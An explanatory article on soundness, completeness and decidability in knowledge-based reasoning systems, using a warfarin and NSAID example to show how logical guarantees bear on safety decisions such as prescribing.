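# Soundness and completeness of knowledge-base reasoning in AI systems used for safety decisions

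## What a knowledge base is, and what soundness and completeness promise

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules, called its knowledge base. The facts and rules are written as sentences in a formal language. For example, a knowledge base might contain the fact that a certain drug belongs to a certain class and the rule that drugs of that class are dangerous for certain patients. A separate component, the inference engine, works out what follows from these sentences. Engineers have built diagnosis tools, planners and medical expert systems this way, and people rely on the output of these systems when they decide whether a prescription, an action or an answer is safe.

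Logicians judge the inference engine by its soundness and completeness. Roughly, a sound engine derives only what follows from the stored sentences, and a complete engine derives everything that follows from them. Neither standard covers whether the stored sentences are true or whether they include the information needed for the decision.

### Sentences, an engine, and two operations

The standard account of such systems is Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004), which compares two small programs that print the colours of things. The first has each answer written into a print instruction, such as "if asked about snow, print 'white'". The second keeps a separate list of statements (snow is white, the sky is yellow, grass is made of vegetation, vegetation is green) and a general rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Both programs print the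 same answers, including the wrong one about the sky.

Only the program with the separate list is knowledge-based, because an outsider can read its entries as statements about the world and the program behaves as it does because of them. Deleting the entry about vegetation stops it from printing "green" for grass, and correcting the entry about the sky changes the behaviour of every routine that uses colours. The entries don't have to be true. The program reasons from the false entry that the sky is yellow in the same way as it does from the true entry that snow is white.

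Brachman and Levesque concede that a program usually runs faster when its knowledge is built into its procedures. They argue for storing knowledge separately because designers often cannot foresee how a piece of it will be used. For example, someone who reads that about half of Peru's population lives in the Andes keeps the fact as a statement because they do not know which later question it will help to answer.

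A user can tell a knowledge base a sentence and ask it whether a given sentence follows from what it contains. *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (Levesque, 1984) defines a knowledge base by these two operations rather than by its internal data structures.

Answering a question from a knowledge base can require inference as well as lookup. Suppose a knowledge base records that a patient is allergic to one medication, and that anyone allergic to that medication is also allergic to a second. If a doctor wants to prescribe the second, a search for an entry linking the patient to that drug finds nothing, but the two entries together imply that the patient is allergic to it. Brachman and Levesque use this example in their lecture slides to explain why a store of facts needs an inference engine.

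### Ann, warfarin and ibuprofen

A slightly larger example makes the definitions concrete. Ann takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen is one of the nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs, a family of common painkillers. The knowledge base has two rules and two facts:

- ∀d (NSAID(d) → RaisesBleedingRisk(d))
- ∀d ∀p (RaisesBleedingRisk(d) ∧ TakesWarfarin(p) → Unsafe(d, p))
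- NSAID(ibuprofen)
- TakesWarfarin(ann)

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬, used below, means "not". The formulas mean that every NSAID raises bleeding risk, that anything that raises bleeding risk is unsafe for anyone who takes warfarin, that ibuprofen is an NSAID, and that Ann takes warfarin.

The rules simplify the medicine for illustration, and a hospital would want more detailed ones, but the danger behind them is real. An NSAID taken with warfarin nearly doubles the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding compared with warfarin alone, according to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*. The risk varies by NSAID, and the review *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* associates the newer, more selective ones, such as celecoxib, with less bleeding than the rest. The yes-or-no label "unsafe"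 also leaves out how large the risk is. Among the patients on oral anticoagulants in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk of major bleeding, stroke and systemic embolism?*, there were about 17 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years without an NSAID and about 45 with one. At the higher rate, most people who took both for a year would have no major bleed.

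### Interpretation and entailment

To a computer, "ibuprofen" is a string of characters. An interpretation connects such strings to things. It consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and an assignment. The domain can contain anything; Brachman and Levesque list garages, unicorns and chunks of peanut butter among the possibilities. The assignment gives each name one object from the domain, each property symbol the set of objects that have the property, and each relation symbol the set of pairs (or longer sequences) that stand in the relation. Every sentence in the language is then either true or false in that interpretation.

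A knowledge base KB entails a sentence α, written KB ⊨ α, when α is true in every interpretation in which all of KB is true. Equivalently, no interpretation makes all of KB true and α false. The definition goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who published it in 1936; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes it as one of the most successful mathematical accounts of a philosophical concept. (Logicians call an interpretation in which all of KB is true a "model" of KB, which has nothing to do with language models.)

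The four sentences about Ann entail Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann). In any interpretation where all four are true, the object named by "ibuprofen" belongs to the set assigned to NSAID. Since the rule about NSAIDs is true, that object also belongs to the set assigned to RaisesBleedingRisk. The object named by "ann" belongs to the set assigned to TakesWarfarin. Since the rule about warfarin is true, the pair of objects is in the relation assigned to Unsafe, so Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) is true.

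That argument did not depend on pharmacology. Suppose "ibuprofen" names a toll bridge and "ann" names a lorry driver. Let NSAID mean "is a toll bridge", RaisesBleedingRisk mean "charges motorists", and TakesWarfarin mean "is a motorist", and let Unsafe(x, y) mean that x would charge motorist y. All four sentences are still true, and so is Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann), which now means that the bridge would charge the driver.

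The knowledge base does not entail that paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is unsafe for Ann, because all four sentences can be true while Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) is false. This is the case in an interpretation with three objects, ibuprofen, paracetamol and Ann, where ibuprofen is the only NSAID and the only thing that raises bleeding risk, Ann is the only one on warfarin, and Unsafe holds only of the pair (ibuprofen, Ann).

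If we add the pair (paracetamol, Ann) to the relation Unsafe and change nothing else, the four sentences stay true, because the warfarin rule gives one way for a drug to be unsafe and does not rule out others. But ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) is false in this interpretation, so the knowledge base does not entail that paracetamol is safe for her either. Both interpretations fit the entries, so we cannot tell from the entries which one matches Ann's actual situation.

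The same method shows why the rules are needed. Without the rule about NSAIDs, the remaining sentences would allow an interpretation in which ibuprofen is an NSAID but raises no risk, so the warning about ibuprofen would no longer follow. In Brachman and Levesque's example, "Fido is a dog" does not entail "Fido is a mammal", because in some interpretations the set of dogs includes Fido and the set of mammals is empty. Designers have to add the sentence that all dogs are mammals. As they add more connecting sentences like this, fewer unintended interpretations remain, and what the knowledge base entails comes closer to what is true in the world they had in mind.

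### Sound and complete procedures

Entailment is defined over all interpretations, and there are infinitely many of them, so no program can check them one by one. An inference engine manipulates the sentences themselves. If a procedure derives α from KB by such manipulation, the notation is KB ⊢ α. The two properties relate what the procedure does to what the knowledge base entails:

- A procedure is sound if, whenever KB ⊢ α, also KB ⊨ α. It derives only sentences that the knowledge base entails.
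- A procedure is complete if, whenever KB ⊨ α, also KB ⊢ α. It derives every sentence that the knowledge base entails.

Either property is easy to get alone. A procedure that derives nothing is sound, and one that derives every sentence in the language is complete. A more realistic example is a program that only retrieves stored entries. It is sound, because a stored sentence is true whenever the whole knowledge base is true, but incomplete, because it never derives the warning about ibuprofen. A program that flags every painkiller as unsafe for anyone on warfarin is unsound, because it derives Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), which the four sentences do not entail. It is unsound even if paracetamol is in fact unsafe for Ann, because soundness depends on what the entries entail.

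Some entailments are harder to derive than the one about ibuprofen. Brachman and Levesque describe a stack of three blocks in which the top block is green, the bottom one is not, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. It follows that a green block sits directly on one that is not green. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom block, which is not green. If the middle block is not green, the green top block sits on it. A procedure that only applies if-then rules to established facts never reaches this conclusion, because it can't establish whether the middle block is green. A complete procedure for a language that can express such puzzles has to reason by cases.

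Some procedures are both sound and complete for full first-order logic, the language with "for every" and "there is" from which the medication rules come. The definition of completeness above requires only that they eventually derive every entailed sentence, so a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether an answer is on its way. Textbooks appear to disagree on whether such procedures exist because they differ on what a procedure must do when the answer is no. Brachman and Levesque write that no automated process can have both properties, but they have in mind a procedure that always halts with a verdict, and none exists for first-order logic. *Knowledge-Based Agents*, a set of lecture notes from UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County), uses the weaker requirement and describes a procedure that has both.

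### The guarantee and its "if"

Truth in all interpretations, including those about toll bridges, matters to anyone who cares about Ann because the computer cannot single out the right interpretation. David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain this in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023). A designer chooses part of the world to describe, decides what each symbol means there, and writes sentences that are true on that reading, which is called the intended interpretation. The computer receives only the sentences, with no access to Ann, the drug, or what the designer meant by "unsafe".

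Entailment gets round this. Whatever the intended interpretation is, if all the entries are true in it, then it is one of the interpretations that the definition of entailment covers, and every entailed sentence is true in it as well. Put together with soundness, this gives the following guarantee:

If every sentence in the knowledge base is true in the intended interpretation and the inference procedure is sound, then every sentence the procedure derives is also true in that interpretation.

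Soundness guarantees a true conclusion as long as the entries from which it follows are true, so an error in an unrelated entry doesn't affect the warning about ibuprofen. But suppose Ann's doctor took her off warfarin last month and nobody updated the record. The engine still derives Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) by valid steps, so checking those steps won't reveal the error. The conclusion might still be true, since Ann might have a stomach ulcer that makes ibuprofen unsafe for her, but soundness doesn't guarantee a conclusion that depends on a false premise.

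The phrase "the intended interpretation" also requires a single reading from start to finish. If the person who wrote the warfarin rule used "unsafe" to mean "have a pharmacist check this" and the doctor reads it as "never prescribe", the entries may be true as the writer meant them while the conclusion is false as the doctor reads it. The chapter *5.1 Propositions* in an earlier edition of the textbook advises designers to document what each symbol means, so that other people can understand the entries and check whether they are true.

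The guarantee also covers only what the engine derives. Poole and Mackworth's system answers "yes" to a query if the sentence follows from the knowledge base and "no" if it doesn't, and they warn that "no" does not mean the sentence is false. Such a system answers "no" to the query Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), which a doctor in a hurry could easily mistake for a clearance. Completeness makes the "no" more informative only about the entries in the knowledge base. It guarantees that the engine has not missed a proof, so some interpretation fits every entry and makes the sentence false, but that interpretation may not match the real world.

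### Words with more than one meaning

Philosophers apply "sound" to arguments as well as to procedures, and the difference between the two uses matters for safety. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound procedure produces valid arguments, but it can still produce an unsound one if a premise is false, as with the outdated record of Ann's warfarin. It is clearer to keep "sound" for procedures and to call a knowledge base "true" when all of its sentences hold in the world as its users mean them.

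"Complete" also has two meanings. Logicians call a knowledge base complete if, for every sentence α in its language, it entails either α or ¬α. The medication example is not complete in this sense, since it entails neither answer about paracetamol, and running a complete procedure on it does not change that. Kurt Gödel's two best-known theorems use the word in these two different senses. His completeness theorem shows that first-order logic has a procedure that derives everything entailed. His incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent set of axioms that a program could list, and that includes enough arithmetic, settles every arithmetical question. A designer can get answers to open questions by treating whatever the engine cannot derive as false (the closed-world assumption), but that adds a claim about the world that the entries do not support.

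A third matter is coverage, which is whether the knowledge base contains the facts and rules that bear on the decision. Doctors often choose paracetamol for pain after surgery, but Thrush, Simonds and colleagues (2023), in *Acetaminophen and warfarin*, warn dermatologic surgeons that combining the two drugs can slow clotting too far and raise the risk of bleeding after an operation. The usual measure of clotting time for patients on warfarin is the international normalized ratio, or INR, which rises as clotting slows. In reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about patients on warfarin, analysed in *The association between warfarin usage and international normalized ratio increase*, paracetamol had the strongest association with a raised INR of all the drugs taken alongside warfarin. Such reports cannot prove that paracetamol was the cause, but they are a reason to include a rule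 about it. The example knowledge base has no such rule, so it would derive no warning even if all its entries were true and its engine were both sound and complete. Adding ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) would let it answer whether paracetamol is unsafe for Ann, but the interaction would still be missing.

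## How an inference engine finds proofs, and where it stops short

Forward chaining and resolution are standard ways for an inference engine to derive conclusions from stored sentences. Both are sound, but each is complete only in a particular sense.

### Forward chaining on the medication rules

The four sentences about Ann already form a program in Datalog, a language of if-then rules without function symbols. (A function symbol builds new names out of old ones, as "the doctor of Ann" does out of "Ann".) A forward-chaining engine keeps a list of facts, looks for facts that match the if-part of a rule, and adds the then-part to the list:

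- Round 1: the list holds NSAID(ibuprofen) and TakesWarfarin(ann). The rule about NSAIDs, with ibuprofen in place of d, adds RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen).
- Round 2: the rule about warfarin, with ibuprofen for d and ann for p, adds Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann).
- Round 3: no rule adds anything, and the engine stops.

The list of facts is at a fixed point when the rules can no longer extend it. The engine must reach one because Datalog rules cannot introduce new names. With two names, three properties and one relation between pairs, the language can express only ten facts, and the engine started with two of them.

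Forward chaining is sound because each step preserves truth. If every entry in the knowledge base is true in an interpretation, then everything the rules add in the first round is also true in that interpretation, and by the same reasoning, so is everything they add in later rounds.

Completeness takes a different argument, and *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* (Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) gives it in a form that a computer can check. The final list can be read as the full description of a small world, where the four listed facts are true and every other fact is false. Every rule also holds in that world, because a rule could fail only if its if-part were true and its then-part false, and then the engine would have had another fact to add. The world is therefore an interpretation in which the whole knowledge base is true and every fact missing from the list is false, so the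 knowledge base entails none of the missing facts. With paracetamol added to the names, this is the same three-object interpretation that showed why Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) does not follow.

The argument covers only single facts about named things. The knowledge base also entails the general sentence that every NSAID is unsafe for everyone on warfarin, but forward chaining never produces that sentence.

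### Resolution on the same question

Resolution handles full first-order logic. To find out whether a query follows, the engine adds the negation of the query to the knowledge base and searches for a contradiction. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Resolution*, begin by rewriting every sentence as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The rule that every NSAID raises bleeding risk becomes "d is not an NSAID, or d raises bleeding risk". For the query Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann), the engine starts from five clauses:

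1. ¬NSAID(d) ∨ RaisesBleedingRisk(d)
2. ¬RaisesBleedingRisk(d) ∨ ¬TakesWarfarin(p) ∨ Unsafe(d, p)
3. NSAID(ibuprofen)
4. TakesWarfarin(ann)
5. ¬Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann)

The sign ∨ means "or", and clause 5 is the negated query. There is a single rule of inference. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, strikes out that pair, and joins whatever is left into a new clause. The variables can take any values that make the two statements match. Four steps are enough:

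6. ¬RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen) ∨ ¬TakesWarfarin(ann), from 2 and 5
7. ¬RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen), from 4 and 6
8. ¬NSAID(ibuprofen), from 1 and 7
9. the empty clause, from 3 and 8

The empty clause offers no alternatives, so no interpretation makes it true.

The rule is sound. In any interpretation where "p or A" and "not p or B" are both true, B must be true if p is true, and A must be true if p is false. Either way, the clause the rule produces, "A or B", is true. A derivation of the empty clause therefore shows that no interpretation makes all five starting clauses true, so the entries entail the query.

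Resolution cannot derive every entailed sentence. For example, TakesWarfarin(ann) entails that Ann takes warfarin or paracetamol is an NSAID, since the first half is enough to make the sentence true. Resolution never builds this clause from the entries, because the entries don't supply the second half. But an engine that receives the clause as a query negates it, obtains ¬TakesWarfarin(ann) as one of the results, and resolves that with TakesWarfarin(ann) to reach the empty clause in one step. Resolution is refutation-complete, which means it can derive the empty clause from any set of clauses that cannot all be true together. A question-answering system needs only this property, because it can test any query by adding the query's negation to the entries and looking for a contradiction.

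It also covers reasoning by cases, as in the puzzle of the three stacked blocks. The proof shows that a green block sits on one that isn't green, but doesn't identify which green block it is. In a medical system, the same kind of reasoning could prove that one of two drugs is dangerous without identifying which one.

### Searches that never end

The engine runs forever on some queries. Brachman and Levesque give a knowledge base with one rule about whole numbers: if x+1 is less than y, then x is less than y. When asked whether 0 is less than 0, the engine tries to prove that 1 is less than 0, which requires proving that 2 is less than 0, and so on. The query doesn't follow from the rule, but the engine never reports that.

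A more sophisticated engine could detect this particular loop, but no engine can detect all of them. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a complete procedure, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure can also halt with a correct "no" on every query that doesn't follow. This is because first-order logic can describe the running of any computer program, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop.

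An engine that uses a refutation-complete rule can also be incomplete because of the order in which it searches. If it follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying the next, it can get stuck on an endless branch and never reach a short proof on another. It will find that proof if it advances all branches in turn.

Even a small extension to Datalog can remove the guarantee that reasoning will stop. Existential rules can state that something exists without naming it, such as "every patient on warfarin has a doctor". The usual algorithm for these rules, called the chase, creates a placeholder for the unnamed doctor and continues applying the rules. If another rule states that every doctor has a doctor, the chase creates placeholders without end. Gerlach (2026), in *The Chase in Lean*, describes the chase as sound, complete and possibly non-terminating, and warns that intuition about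 this seemingly simple procedure can mislead researchers.

### How hard the decidable cases are

An engine that is sure to stop may still take too long. Complexity theorists sort problems by how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. The table lists the languages from easiest to hardest.

| Language | What the engine has to decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Datalog, with the rules fixed and the facts as input | whether a fact follows | P-complete |
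| Propositional logic (no "for every" or "there is") | whether a sentence follows | coNP-complete |
| ALC, with general axioms | whether one category falls under another | ExpTime-complete |
| SROIQ | whether the knowledge base is consistent | N2ExpTime-complete |
| First-order logic | whether a sentence follows | undecidable |

Problems in P have algorithms whose running time is bounded by a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. ExpTime-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. The bound for N2ExpTime is doubly exponential, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for input size n, even for a machine that always guesses right. The complexity of reasoning in Datalog rises to ExpTime if the rules count as input along with the facts.

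ALC and SROIQ are description logics, languages for defining categories and the relations between them. ALC provides "and", "or", "not", and statements about some or all of the things related to a given thing. SROIQ adds counting, inverse relations and chains of relations, and it underlies OWL 2, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for ontologies (formal vocabularies of a field).

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even in propositional logic, some contradictory sets of clauses have only exponentially long refutations by resolution. An engine that chose the right step every time would still need exponential time to write one of these refutations down.

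These are worst cases, and real knowledge bases are often much easier to reason over. Tantow and colleagues ran the Datalog engine Nemo on GALEN, a medical ontology written in a restricted form of OWL that Datalog rules can handle. Nemo derived more than 1.8 million facts in about eight seconds on a mid-range laptop.

### What a time-out does to completeness

Engineers usually deal with the hard cases by setting a time limit. If the engine has found no proof by then, it returns "unknown". The engine is still sound, since stopping early adds no false derivations. But it is no longer complete, because it misses every entailed sentence whose proof takes too long. The completeness theorem applies to the procedure without a time limit.

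In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1985), Levesque and Brachman grant that answering "unknown" is a much milder error than answering "yes" when the answer should have been "no". They still call a time limit on the theorem prover a pseudo-solution, because the answers then depend on the prover's details and the resources it gets as well as on the knowledge base, and nobody can say in advance which consequences the system will find.

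How much this matters depends on how soon someone needs the answer. A mathematician with an open problem may be content to let a prover run for months. Levesque and Brachman contrast this with a robot that has to know whether it is raining before it can act. They grant that the robot might do all right on average, but note that nobody seems able to say what an average question looks like. A prescribing system is more like the robot, because the doctor wants an answer while the patient is in the room.

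### Saying less in order to prove more

Levesque and Brachman propose restricting the language until complete reasoning takes a practical amount of time. They argue that first-order logic is powerful for designers of knowledge bases mostly because it lets them leave details unspecified. With "or", a designer can record that Ann takes one of two blood thinners without knowing which, but a table of facts can't hold such an entry. When the knowledge base leaves no such details open, the engine no longer has to reason by cases and can mostly look things up and count.

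Adding a single construct to a description language can make reasoning in it much harder. FL⁻ is a small language for describing categories, such as patients all of whose prescriptions are safe. An algorithm can decide whether one FL⁻ category must include another in time that grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. A second language, FL, adds an operator that narrows a relation, so it can also describe patients all of whose *painkiller* prescriptions are safe. For FL, the same problem is co-NP-hard. The proof translates propositional sentences into descriptions so that one sentence implies another exactly when one category falls under the other.

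FL has neither "or" nor "not", so it is surprising that the new operator makes reasoning so much harder. It does this by indirectly introducing reasoning by cases. Every patient either has a painkiller prescription or has none, and for a patient with none, it is trivially true that all their painkiller prescriptions are safe. So each patient fits at least one of two descriptions, "has a painkiller prescription" and "has only safe painkiller prescriptions", and an engine may have to consider both possibilities for every such pair of descriptions.

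Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil attacked this programme in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991). They argued that languages restricted in this way leave out so much of what users need to say that a supposedly general-purpose system stops being generally useful. They thought designers should judge such a system by its overall usefulness, as in decision theory, rather than by soundness, completeness and worst-case running time. They favoured fully expressive languages with approximate reasoning. Cyc, a very large knowledge base of common sense, also gives up completeness for expressiveness and speed.

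The objection is especially strong for safety. If the language cannot express that Ann takes one of two blood thinners, the designer has to guess or leave the entry out. The engine is then complete with respect to a poorer knowledge base, and the apparent gain in completeness is partly a loss of coverage. Levesque and Brachman partly concede this when they write that a system which picks up knowledge piecemeal may have no alternative to full first-order logic. Their approach has the advantage that people can read a language definition and see what it excludes, but they cannot tell from a time limit which proofs it will cut short.

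Access-Limited Logic, which Crawford and Kuipers (1990) describe in *ALL*, divides the knowledge base into partitions. While answering a query, the engine applies rules backwards (from the conclusion to be proved to the conditions it depends on) only within the query's own partition. It can retrieve facts already stored in other partitions but does not apply rules there. The computation an operation requires therefore grows polynomially with the size of the part of the knowledge base it can reach, however large the rest is.

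Suppose a hospital adds the rule that a pharmacist must review any drug that raises bleeding risk, and stores it in a different partition from the rule about NSAIDs. A user asks whether ibuprofen needs a review. The engine looks in storage for the fact that ibuprofen raises bleeding risk, doesn't find it, and fails to prove that a review is needed. If the user first asks whether ibuprofen raises bleeding risk, the engine derives that fact and stores it, and can then prove that ibuprofen needs a review.

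Crawford and Kuipers call an engine Socratically complete if, for every query that follows from the knowledge base, there is some series of preliminary queries after which the engine will answer it. They prove this property for a version of their logic without negation. Their program, Algernon, at first failed a puzzle about which of three men is a bank's cashier, which is its manager and which is its teller. It solved the puzzle after three leading questions, such as "If Smith were the manager, how could he earn more than the manager?"

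The theorem shows that helpful questions exist, but someone still has to think of them. That suits a user exploring a problem, but it is less reassuring for a doctor who doesn't suspect an interaction and so has no reason to ask the question that would reveal it.

### Whether the software matches the theorem

All these theorems are about abstract procedures, and a program that implements one can have bugs. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which are engines for logical formulas that also involve arithmetic, text strings and other data. A solver returns "sat" if some choice of values makes the formula true, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if it cannot determine which. It can serve as an inference engine in the same way as resolution. If it is given the knowledge base with the negated query and returns "unsat", the query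 follows.

Z3 and CVC4 (now succeeded by cvc5) are the most widely used solvers. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) tested them with formulas whose right answer was known in advance. Their tool combines two formulas that both have solutions, for instance one about x and one about y. It introduces a new variable z that stands for x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. The combined formula looks quite different from the original two but must still have a solution, so a solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, including 29 soundness bugs (24 in Z3 and five in CVC4).

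A simpler method found far more bugs. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a 212-line tool that swaps one operator in a formula for another of the same type, such as "equals" for "differs from", and compares the solvers' answers. Over a year the team reported 1,092 bugs, and the developers confirmed 819, including 184 soundness bugs. In one case, Z3 wrongly returned "sat" (satisfiable) for a formula stating that every integer is even, that is, that for every integer a there is an integer b with 2b = a.

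Software testers call any wrong "sat" or "unsat" a soundness bug, but logicians use the term more narrowly. In their terms, a wrong "sat" is a failure of completeness, because the solver misses a proof. Z3 returned a wrong "sat" for a formula equivalent to "every integer is even", so it would have failed to prove that not every integer is even. A wrong "unsat" is a failure of soundness, because it amounts to a proof of something that doesn't follow. Z3 made this error too, on a formula equivalent to 2a/a = a/a = 1. The formula has a solution at a = 0 because the solvers' standard input language allows division by zero to take any value.

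*Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (Winterer, 2024) reports that the campaign had found 1,825 bugs by July 2024, including 483 soundness bugs. The thesis also covers cases where a solver gives up for no good reason. For example, cvc5 found a solution to a formula requiring the product of two numbers to be 1, but answered "unknown" when the product only had to be at least 1, although any solution to the first formula also solves the second.

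These counts partly reflect how hard people looked for bugs, and the tools test odd formulas that ordinary users may never write, so the counts are not error rates. Developers had fixed 349 of the 483 soundness bugs, and when Winterer ran 61 successive releases on eight million small formulas, the recent ones were more correct. But new features bring new bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used language models to write test generators from the solvers' documentation and found 43 more confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, some in recently added features.

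Engines for ontologies have the same problem. Their answers have differed often enough that the organisers of the OWL Reasoner Evaluation, a contest between these engines, settled disputed answers by majority vote. A vote is less reliable than a proof, especially if several engines share the same mistake.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Z3 and cvc5 each have more than half a million lines of code, and nobody expects to prove programs of that size correct. Instead, the engine can produce evidence with each answer for a much smaller program to check. Because the checker doesn't have to find the proof, it can be simple enough for people to verify once.

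Tantow and colleagues built such a checker for Datalog in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a theorem only together with a proof it can check step by step). The evidence is a proof tree. For Ann, the root is Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann). RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen) and TakesWarfarin(ann) are directly below it, and NSAID(ibuprofen) is below RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen). The checker confirms that each fact at the bottom is in the database and that every other fact follows from those directly beneath it by one of the rules. They proved in Lean that the checker accepts a tree exactly when it is valid, and that the facts with valid trees are exactly those that the knowledge base entails. If a fact's tree passes, the knowledge base therefore entails that fact, even if the engine that produced the tree has bugs.

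Checking took less than half a second for 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions from GALEN. Trees can become very large when a proof uses the same intermediate result many times, because a tree repeats the whole argument for that result each time. In a test designed to provoke this, the tree needed 313 megabytes and 16 seconds, while a graph that stores each result once needed 16 kilobytes and less than a tenth of a second.

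*A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (2026) embeds the rule language directly in the Lean proof assistant, so Lean accepts a Datalog conclusion, like any other theorem, only with a valid proof. Other researchers have written whole Datalog engines with correctness proofs, but Tantow and colleagues report that these prototypes cannot yet handle as much data as ordinary engines.

Some errors can go undetected even with a certificate. In the experiments, the checker was not given the database, and it treated any fact with nothing beneath it in the tree as a stored fact. It would therefore have accepted a tree consisting only of Unsafe(paracetamol, ann). The paper recommends listing the stored facts explicitly in real use. Even then, the checker cannot detect whether the engine read the facts and rules correctly from the hospital's files.

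The larger gap is that the engine can miss answers. Suppose a bug makes it skip the warfarin rule. It then reports three facts about Ann and ibuprofen, each with a valid proof tree, but omits the warning. Checking every tree would not reveal the omission, because no tree shows that the list is complete.

Certifying completeness requires a second check, and Tantow and colleagues provide a first version. It tests whether any rule would add a fact to the full list of reported facts. On the faulty list, the warfarin rule still applies to RaisesBleedingRisk(ibuprofen) and TakesWarfarin(ann), so the check fails and reports that rule. If no rule adds anything, and the list contains every stored fact, then by the fixed-point argument it contains every fact that the knowledge base entails. Unlike a spot check of individual proofs, this check must cover the whole output, and it has not yet been optimised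 for large knowledge bases.

Rules that depend on the absence of a fact are even harder to certify. The evidence for a conclusion such as "no interaction is on record, so the drug is allowed" has to cover every fact that could have counted as an interaction. As of 2025, no certificate checker existed for Datalog with this kind of negation.

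## How a logical answer becomes a safety decision

When a doctor asks whether paracetamol is unsafe for Ann, the knowledge base may entail Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), or neither. But the doctor must either prescribe the drug or not. Someone has to decide what happens when the knowledge base entails neither, and that choice determines which faults in the engine can hurt Ann.

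### Two decision rules

An approve-if-proved rule allows an action only when the engine has derived that it is safe, while a block-if-proved rule allows an action unless the engine has derived that it is dangerous. The four sentences about Ann entail neither that paracetamol is safe for her nor that it is dangerous, so the first rule blocks it and the second allows it.

If all the entries are true, faults in the engine can have these effects:

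| Fault in the engine | Approve-if-proved | Block-if-proved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound: it derives something the entries do not entail | harmful approval | needless refusal |
| Incomplete: it misses something the entries entail | needless refusal | harmful approval |

Suppose the system uses approve-if-proved, and a bug makes the engine derive ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) from the four sentences, which do not entail it. The system approves the drug without grounds, and Ann may bleed if paracetamol slows her clotting too much. Now suppose instead that a specialist has added true entries which do entail that paracetamol is safe for her, but the engine runs out of time before it finds the proof. The system refuses the drug, and Ann stays in pain even though it is safe for her to take.

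Under block-if-proved, a program that flags every painkiller for anyone on warfarin would refuse Ann paracetamol even if she could have taken it. A worse error occurs if paracetamol is dangerous for Ann and this follows from a true rule in the knowledge base, but the engine times out before applying the rule. The doctor then sees no warning and prescribes the drug. An answer of "unknown" is therefore a mild failure only if the decision rule blocks the drug in that case.

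Security engineers generally prefer approve-if-proved, which they call a fail-safe default, partly because people notice its errors. A user who is wrongly locked out complains, and someone looks for the fault, but a user who is wrongly given access to a file has no reason to report it. The argument is weaker in medicine, because refusing a treatment can also harm the patient.

### Why safety is harder to write down than danger

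An approve-if-proved system would refuse Ann every drug in the pharmacy if it had only the four sentences to reason from. As with paracetamol, the sentences all stay true when pairs are added to the relation Unsafe, so they cannot entail that any drug is safe for anyone. The same holds for every set of facts and if-then rules in plain Datalog, because they are all true in an interpretation where every property and relation holds of everything.

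The designer therefore has to add rules that conclude safety. An obvious candidate is:

∀d ∀p (TakesWarfarin(p) ∧ ¬RaisesBleedingRisk(d) → ¬Unsafe(d, p))

This rule is false. A drug that has no effect on bleeding may still damage Ann's liver or set off an allergy. The designer can add conditions about allergies, liver function and dose, but each one tends to bring another to mind. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Their standard example is a rule for crossing a river in a rowing boat. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, they fit each other, and so on.

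Rules about danger are easier to write truthfully than rules about safety, because a danger rule only has to describe one hazard, while a safety rule has to exclude every hazard. If the designer forgets a hazard, the danger rules are still true but don't cover it. A safety rule that omits the same hazard is false, so even a sound engine can draw false conclusions from it.

Approve-if-proved turns part of the coverage problem into a problem about whether the entries are true, and leaves the rest unsolved. I think that is an improvement, because a pharmacist can read a safety rule and object to it, which isn't possible with a danger rule that nobody wrote.

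### The closed-world assumption

Even when a safety rule is true, the engine cannot apply it without negative facts, such as the fact that Ann is not allergic to the drug. Few databases store such facts. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives an example with four teachers and three students. The database lists the four pairs in which a teacher teaches a student, and two of the teachers teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, an engine that relies on entailment names nobody, because no entry rules out that the other two also teach B. The designer could add the eight missing negative facts, but in most domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

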